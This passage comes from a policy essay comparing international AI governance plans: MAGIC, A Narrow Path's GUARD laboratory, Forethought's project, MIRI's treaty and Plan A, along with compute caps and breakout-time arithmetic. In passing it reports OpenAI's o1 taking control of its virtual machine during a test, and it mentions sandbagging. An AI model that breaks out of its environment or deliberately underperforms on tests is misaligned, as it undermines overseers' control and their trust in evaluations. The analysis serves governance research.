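Miotti and Wasil cited some evidence of public support. In a YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned, 78 per cent of British respondents supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI, and 74 per cent thought the government should prevent AI from reaching superhuman capabilities. The second figure is more relevant, but neither shows that voters wanted their government to hand AI development to an international laboratory.

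No country adopted the national cap meant to start the process. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times higher than the proposed cap, and required developers above it to report to the government rather than stop. Miotti and Wasil's deadline for a treaty passed in November 2024. The Council of Europe adopted the first legally binding international treaty on AI that year, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

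Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits more promising incentives for states to sign an agreement than joint research. MAGIC promised to share benefits, but the largest would come from research that it might never be able to release. Scholefield and colleagues also cite a finding by Steven Hoffman and others that treaties work better when they deal with trade or finance and include enforcement. One proposal in their review, by Robert Trager and others, builds on this. An international organisation would certify states that met its standards. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with the rest, so a country that stayed out would lose customers. MAGIC's chip export controls also use trade, but they would put less pressure on a country that could make its own chips.

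Some parts of MAGIC are easier to verify than others. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible method, followed by remote sensing, inspections and, last, monitoring devices in the chips. Customs records and satellite images can help to locate chips and data centres, but they do not show how many operations a training run used, which is what the cap limits. To check that, inspectors would need the operators' records or the monitoring devices, and the devices require further research and perhaps changes to chips already in use.

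The adoption objection still stands, but buy-in depends partly on the design, so the two are less separate than the objection implies. MAGIC would require the United States to close its companies' most advanced projects and depend on an institution it did not control. Scholefield and colleagues propose audits, which would require the country to give up much less, although they too say a treaty would need the United States and China. They also suspect that the public and policymakers may respond only to evidence of concrete harm. If so, MAGIC would be most likely to win support after the kind of serious accident it was meant to prevent.

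### Concentrated power and bureaucracy

A worldwide ban needs institutions that can control what people everywhere do with computers. The podcast's interviewer asked Miotti about the fear that this would be unacceptably authoritarian. Miotti replied that people already accept such limits, since nobody is allowed to build a nuclear or biological weapon in their backyard, and few would want to live without that rule.

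The analogy is a good defence of prohibition. While the cap covers only runs on a thousand chips or more, enforcement can concentrate on data centres and leave ordinary computer users alone, though enforcement would become more intrusive as the cap fell towards forty chips. But the analogy does not justify a monopoly, because several states have nuclear weapons and no international body has the exclusive right to develop them. Miotti had no need to address that difference, since he was defending A Narrow Path in 2024, not MAGIC.

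Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative research note, deals with the monopoly more directly. It compares a project run by several governments, mainly democracies and including the United States, with three alternatives:

| Alternative | What an international project would do better | What it would do worse |
|---|---|---|
| A US government project | Constrain each country's power; gain legitimacy; share benefits; perhaps build a larger lead | Add bureaucracy; involve more actors, which could weaken information security |
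| Regulated private companies | Reduce racing through a likely monopoly; perhaps improve security | Concentrate power; perhaps reduce innovation |
| A UN-led project | Be easier to establish; make fewer concessions to authoritarian states; avoid Security Council deadlock | Have less legitimacy; be less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict |

Forethought tentatively prefers the international project, but its version differs greatly from MAGIC. In Forethought's version, the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, and the project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen and eventually build superintelligence. MAGIC's open membership is closer to that of the UN-led alternative, so MAGIC would probably have more legitimacy than Forethought's coalition but be harder to establish and more prone to deadlock.

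Bureaucracy is less of a problem for MAGIC than for Forethought's project in one respect. Forethought worries that a slow project would fall behind its competitors, but MAGIC would have no legal competitors if its ban held, so it could accept delays in building a stronger system. Bureaucracy could still be disastrous if it kept MAGIC from stopping a dangerous system in time. Incompetence is also a risk however fast MAGIC works, and outsiders would struggle to notice it in such a secretive institution.

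Forethought proposes protections against a takeover by one member. Data centres would be spread across the founding countries, with half in the United States, and leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its models' parameters and divide them among the founding members, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before the parameters could be used. The MAGIC proposal included a kill switch for dangerous AI, but MAGIC itself would have maintained it, and the proposal described no way for a member state to shut MAGIC down.

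A more ambitious proposal from 2026 builds on MAGIC and would place most frontier compute in a few secure facilities under an international organisation. The organisation could halt dangerous work by withdrawing access to compute, and participating states could halt it through collective off-switches or, in extreme cases, by intervening alone. The states' powers would make it harder for the organisation, or anyone who captured it, to use the compute against the members. They would also let a state threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated dispute, and unilateral intervention could mean attacking a facility in another country. For a laboratory whose first duty is to avoid building something dangerous, unnecessary shutdowns are probably the smaller risk. They would do much more harm once hospitals and businesses relied on its systems, so the members would need to agree beforehand which services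 had to keep running when development stopped.

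## From MAGIC to A Narrow Path and the proposals of 2025 and 2026

In October 2024, almost a year after the Bletchley summit, ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. Bilge had written TAISC, the 2023 treaty that capped the compute of its exempt laboratory. *A Narrow Path* also proposes a joint laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Miotti compared GUARD to a CERN for AI, as he and Wasil had described MAGIC. Miotti co-wrote both proposals, and the two laboratories would do similar work, but GUARD would start later and have less freedom.

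### The three phases

The plan has three phases, none of which has superintelligence as a goal. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries immediately pass laws to stop anyone from building AI that people cannot control. Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions so that these laws survive rivalry between states. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", researchers develop a science of intelligence and use it to build "transformative" AI, which could automate a lot of work but would remain a tool.

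Miotti called the 20 years a "forcing function" because a definite number let him and his co-authors check whether each measure would hold for that long. He also thought governments would need about that much time to build institutions and fund the science, while superintelligence might be only three to 15 years away.

Phase 0 does not depend on compute alone, as MAGIC's ban did. It also prohibits three kinds of AI:

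- **AIs that improve other AIs.** The rule covers "found systems", the authors' term for software that mathematical optimisation produces, such as the model behind ChatGPT. It would be illegal for GPT-4 to help considerably with the development of GPT-5. People could still improve AI themselves, and Nvidia could still use AI to design chips.
- **AIs that can break out of their environment.** Miotti's example was OpenAI's o1. During a security test, the task it had to solve was broken, so o1 gained control of the virtual machine, started a new environment and solved the task there. It did not leave the server.
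- **Unbounded AIs.** Before deployment, a developer would have to show that a system lacked particular dangerous abilities. This is fairly easy for AlphaFold, which outputs only protein structures. For a general model, the developer might show that the training data contained no chemistry.

In *Preventing unsafe superintelligence*, David Wood (2024) lists three licences that complete the scheme, one each for training, compute and applications. Under a later ControlAI policy brief, an AI Safety Board would define the thresholds, so a regulator could change them without amending a treaty.

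The licensing rules also test models against remote workers. If a model did the workers' tasks better than they did, regulators would treat it as having crossed a compute threshold, even if better methods had let developers train it with very little compute. But regulators can only test a model after it has been trained, and the case for MAGIC was that this may be too late. The choice of tasks would also matter a great deal, since today's leading models probably already beat remote workers at some kinds of work.

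### What GUARD could do

Phase 1 of A Narrow Path assigns inspection and research to separate bodies. An International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the IAEA, would monitor stocks of compute and check that each country enforced the safety conditions and ran a licensing system. GUARD, the laboratory, would do research more advanced than private companies were allowed to do, under security like that of a national weapons programme. It would share results with member countries once it had proved them safe, though it might release the most sensitive only to governments.

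| | MAGIC | A Narrow Path |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | A few national bans, then a treaty that creates the laboratory | National safety laws, then international bodies, then transformative AI |
| What companies may build | Models below 10^24 FLOP | Narrow AI, and general AI that meets the safety conditions and licensing rules |
| What the joint laboratory may build | Anything it can prove safe | More advanced AI than companies may build, short of superintelligence |
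| The laboratory's monopoly | All development above the limit | The range between the companies' limit and superintelligence |
| Length of the ban | Open-ended | At least 20 years |
| What would lift the ban | Proof that a more capable system is safe | Knowing how to control superintelligence |

GUARD's upper limit is the most important change. It answers much of the objection to MAGIC's exemption, because the laboratory would no longer have permission to build what everyone else was forbidden to build. But Miotti admitted that researchers cannot yet tell how much intelligence amounts to superintelligence, and said they would need a measurement science to set the limit. The plan puts that science in Phase 2 and GUARD in Phase 1. Wood wanted work on the science to start urgently, but GUARD might still have to begin before that work was finished. TAISC's ceiling was cruder, but inspectors could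 have calculated it.

Dual use is also a problem. The podcast's interviewer asked whether a country like Nigeria would ever receive GUARD's best results if they could also be used as weapons. Miotti agreed that misuse would persist even after researchers had solved control, and that some results would have to stay restricted. Such restrictions make the promised benefits less certain for the countries that most need a reason to join.

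### Breakout time

Inspectors can verify a limit on training runs only if they know how many operations each run used. *A Narrow Path* also limits the total computing power of each data centre, which inspectors can check by counting chips. If an operator then starts an illegal run, this limit determines how long the run will take. Miotti borrowed the name for this interval, "breakout time", from nuclear arms control. *AI Breakout Time* cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent. That deal restricted Iran's enrichment programme so that an attempt to build a bomb quickly would still take long enough for others to notice.

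The basic calculation is simple:

breakout time = compute needed for the illegal run ÷ speed of the data centre

Suppose, as an illustration, that the cap is 10^18 operations per second. About 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach this at half their peak speed. By Epoch AI's estimate, the largest training runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a run of that size would take:

(5 × 10^26) ÷ 10^18 = 5 × 10^8 seconds, or about 16 years

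An operator who smuggled in another 2,000 chips would still need eight years to finish the run. Miotti, however, described the plan's limit as "pretty high". If the cap were ten times higher, the run would take only 19 months.

Better methods shorten these times far more than smuggling does. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, the operator does best to wait 2.6 years before starting the run. The same capability would then need about one-seventeenth of the compute, and the run would take 11 months, for a total of about three and a half years instead of 16.

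Lowering the cap helps less than one would expect. The MIRI agreement by Scher and colleagues suggests allowing an unmonitored facility no more than 16 H100s or their equivalent. At half speed, the run would take almost 2,000 years on those chips, but an operator who waited seven years for better methods would finish in just under eight years, including the wait. A cap 125 times lower therefore delays the run by less than five years. Methods might improve more slowly under a ban, since researchers could not try them at large scale, but the calculation helps explain why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips.

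The growing number of chips will also make enforcement harder. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which compares several plans for stopping AI development, cites forecasts that the world's AI compute will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Under a fixed cap, owners would have to spread those chips over many more sites, and inspectors would have to visit them all. Miotti thought monitoring and sanctions could deal with anyone who split a training run between sites.

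Breakout time is useful only if governments act on the warning. *AI Breakout Time* attributes the collapse of the Iran deal to reasons largely unrelated to the mechanism. That seems a fair defence of the calculation, but an AI treaty would face the same political pressures.

### Criticism of the plan

Several readers on the forum LessWrong objected to parts of the *A Narrow Path* post. One argued for dropping the ban on AIs improving AIs, because it would prevent few additional dangers and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. The authors replied that their definition of found systems excluded most ordinary software. The reader answered that it still seemed to cover nearly every useful modern AI, including ChatGPT, and called the rule "fairly onerous".

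The reader was right about the scope, although the rule would restrict how people used these systems, not ban them. It would also disrupt more work now than it would have then. Miotti acknowledged in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic were using their models to speed up their own engineers, and this has since become normal practice.

Another reader thought the plan's main weakness was that monitoring large data centres does little to stop algorithmic progress. The ban on AIs improving AIs would partly address this by slowing the progress that AI contributes, so removing it, as the first reader wanted, would make this problem worse. Even with the ban, human researchers could still find better methods, and the remote-worker test would detect the results only if developers submitted their models.

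Another commenter checked the sources in the introduction and judged about half of its claims well supported. The introduction cites a magazine article in which someone gave ChatGPT an IQ test as support for the statement that people can create AI to "rival humanity", and cites nothing for its estimate that superintelligence might cost only tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The commenter thought the first claim was probably true anyway and found the sourcing about as good as in other policy advocacy. These faults weaken the case for urgency but have little bearing on whether the measures would work.

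One reader also proposed that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions to make industry more willing to accept it, but this would bring back some of the commercial pressure that a joint laboratory is supposed to remove. The same reader worried that companies would hesitate to use an expensive kill switch and wanted regulators to control it, which seems a clear improvement. The reader then noticed that the plan's proposed on-chip controls might already lead to this.

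In June 2025 Apart Research, which organises short AI safety research events, held one to look for flaws in the plan. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* reproduces the summary of one entry, in which Gideon Daniel Giftson T. found vague definitions, technically weak rules on capabilities, an unfair licensing system and too few incentives for states to sign. He recommended overseeing chips from the factory onwards and imposing a moratorium on general AI until researchers had better tools to analyse it, but admitted that even this could not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. The reviewer praised the entry for pointing out the lack of incentives and the problem of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

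Another participant examined how the plan might fail in China. The plan relies on national regulators with some independence from politicians, but Chinese regulators answer to the Party and the state. Local officials might protect a laboratory that brought investment to their region, as some protected polluting factories in the 2010s by under-reporting emissions. China would also have less reason to comply once it could make its own advanced chips. The participant proposed relying on competence and outside verification instead of independence, as in China's civil nuclear industry, which the IAEA inspects.

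The criticism about incentives follows partly from the order of the phases. *A Narrow Path* asks countries to give up dangerous development in Phase 0 and offers them GUARD in Phase 1. MAGIC would have introduced its ban and its laboratory together, though it could not have promised countries much either. Offering chips and senior positions at GUARD from the start, as the participant recommended, would be a fairly easy fix.

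### The ban and the laboratory apart

Wood distinguishes between letting only one organisation develop superintelligence, as MAGIC would have done, and banning everyone from developing it until people know how to make it safe. Wood puts Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path* in the second category. The argument for a single organisation is that a pause cannot last, because the means to build superintelligence will spread, so a careful group should build it first. Wood replies that even a careful group could lose control, and that narrow AI could improve monitoring enough to make a pause last. Wood would start with the ban and consider a single developer later, if the science of intelligence went well.

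Since then, the ban has gained its own advocates. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues for hard caps on computation to prevent AGI and superintelligence, and for building other kinds of AI instead. ControlAI's campaign also puts prohibition first. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, reject both a ban on new American data centres and looser regulation, and ask governments to prohibit superintelligence itself. They object that people could still build dangerous AI under a construction ban. That is a reasonable objection to a construction ban on its own, but governments would still need some control over computing power to enforce a ban on superintelligence.

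MIRI's proposed agreement of November 2025 is the most detailed legal version of the ban. Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, and they describe the stages leading to the full agreement. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), Article I forbids members to develop superintelligence or let anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it. The ban would also cover a joint laboratory on a member's territory. The related *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also gives no institution general permission to develop superintelligence.

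MIRI's enforcement goes much further than MAGIC's export controls and possible sanctions. If other methods fail, Article XII recognises a right to conduct narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. This threat would be least credible against nuclear powers, which include the countries most likely to build superintelligence. On the podcast, Miotti had similarly called forcing a nuclear power "quite tricky" and argued for trying cooperation first. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up some benefits of AI, end the United States' lead, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, though less than they expect from the present course.

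The laboratory has separate supporters too. Forethought's international project, for example, would go ahead without a worldwide ban on its competitors.

Some proposals still combine the two. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, would allow only an international laboratory to develop very high-risk AI, and prohibit extreme-risk AI until adequate safety measures existed. GUARD would have almost the same role, developing AI above the limit for companies but below the limit for everyone. *AGI Governance through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, the 2026 proposal with collective off-switches, is the closest of these plans to MAGIC because it would also stop anyone outside its facilities from exceeding agreed levels of capability.

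*Introducing Plan A*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that the United States and China audit each other's data centres and chip factories, so that each could be confident of observing at least 98.5 per cent of the other's chips. The plan includes neither an outright ban nor a single laboratory. Its six authors include Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

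A country that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could still hide the remaining 1.5 per cent, or 15,000, which could finish the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in about two years if the country could connect them. But Plan A does not require either country to hand its most advanced research to a foreign institution, so both would probably find it easier to accept than MAGIC.

### What governments have done

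Governments have mostly used narrower tools. In 2026 the United States used export rules to block Mythos, an Anthropic model. Tech Policy Press's *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that such rules suit the transfer of a file better than a service that anyone can use from anywhere, and that officials were handling these difficulties case by case. MAGIC's export controls would have been simpler in this respect, because they dealt mainly with chips and chipmaking equipment.

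The United States and China have also agreed to talk directly about AI, as almost all of these plans require. The US government announced the dialogue in September 2026, but talks alone do not limit which AI systems either country may train.
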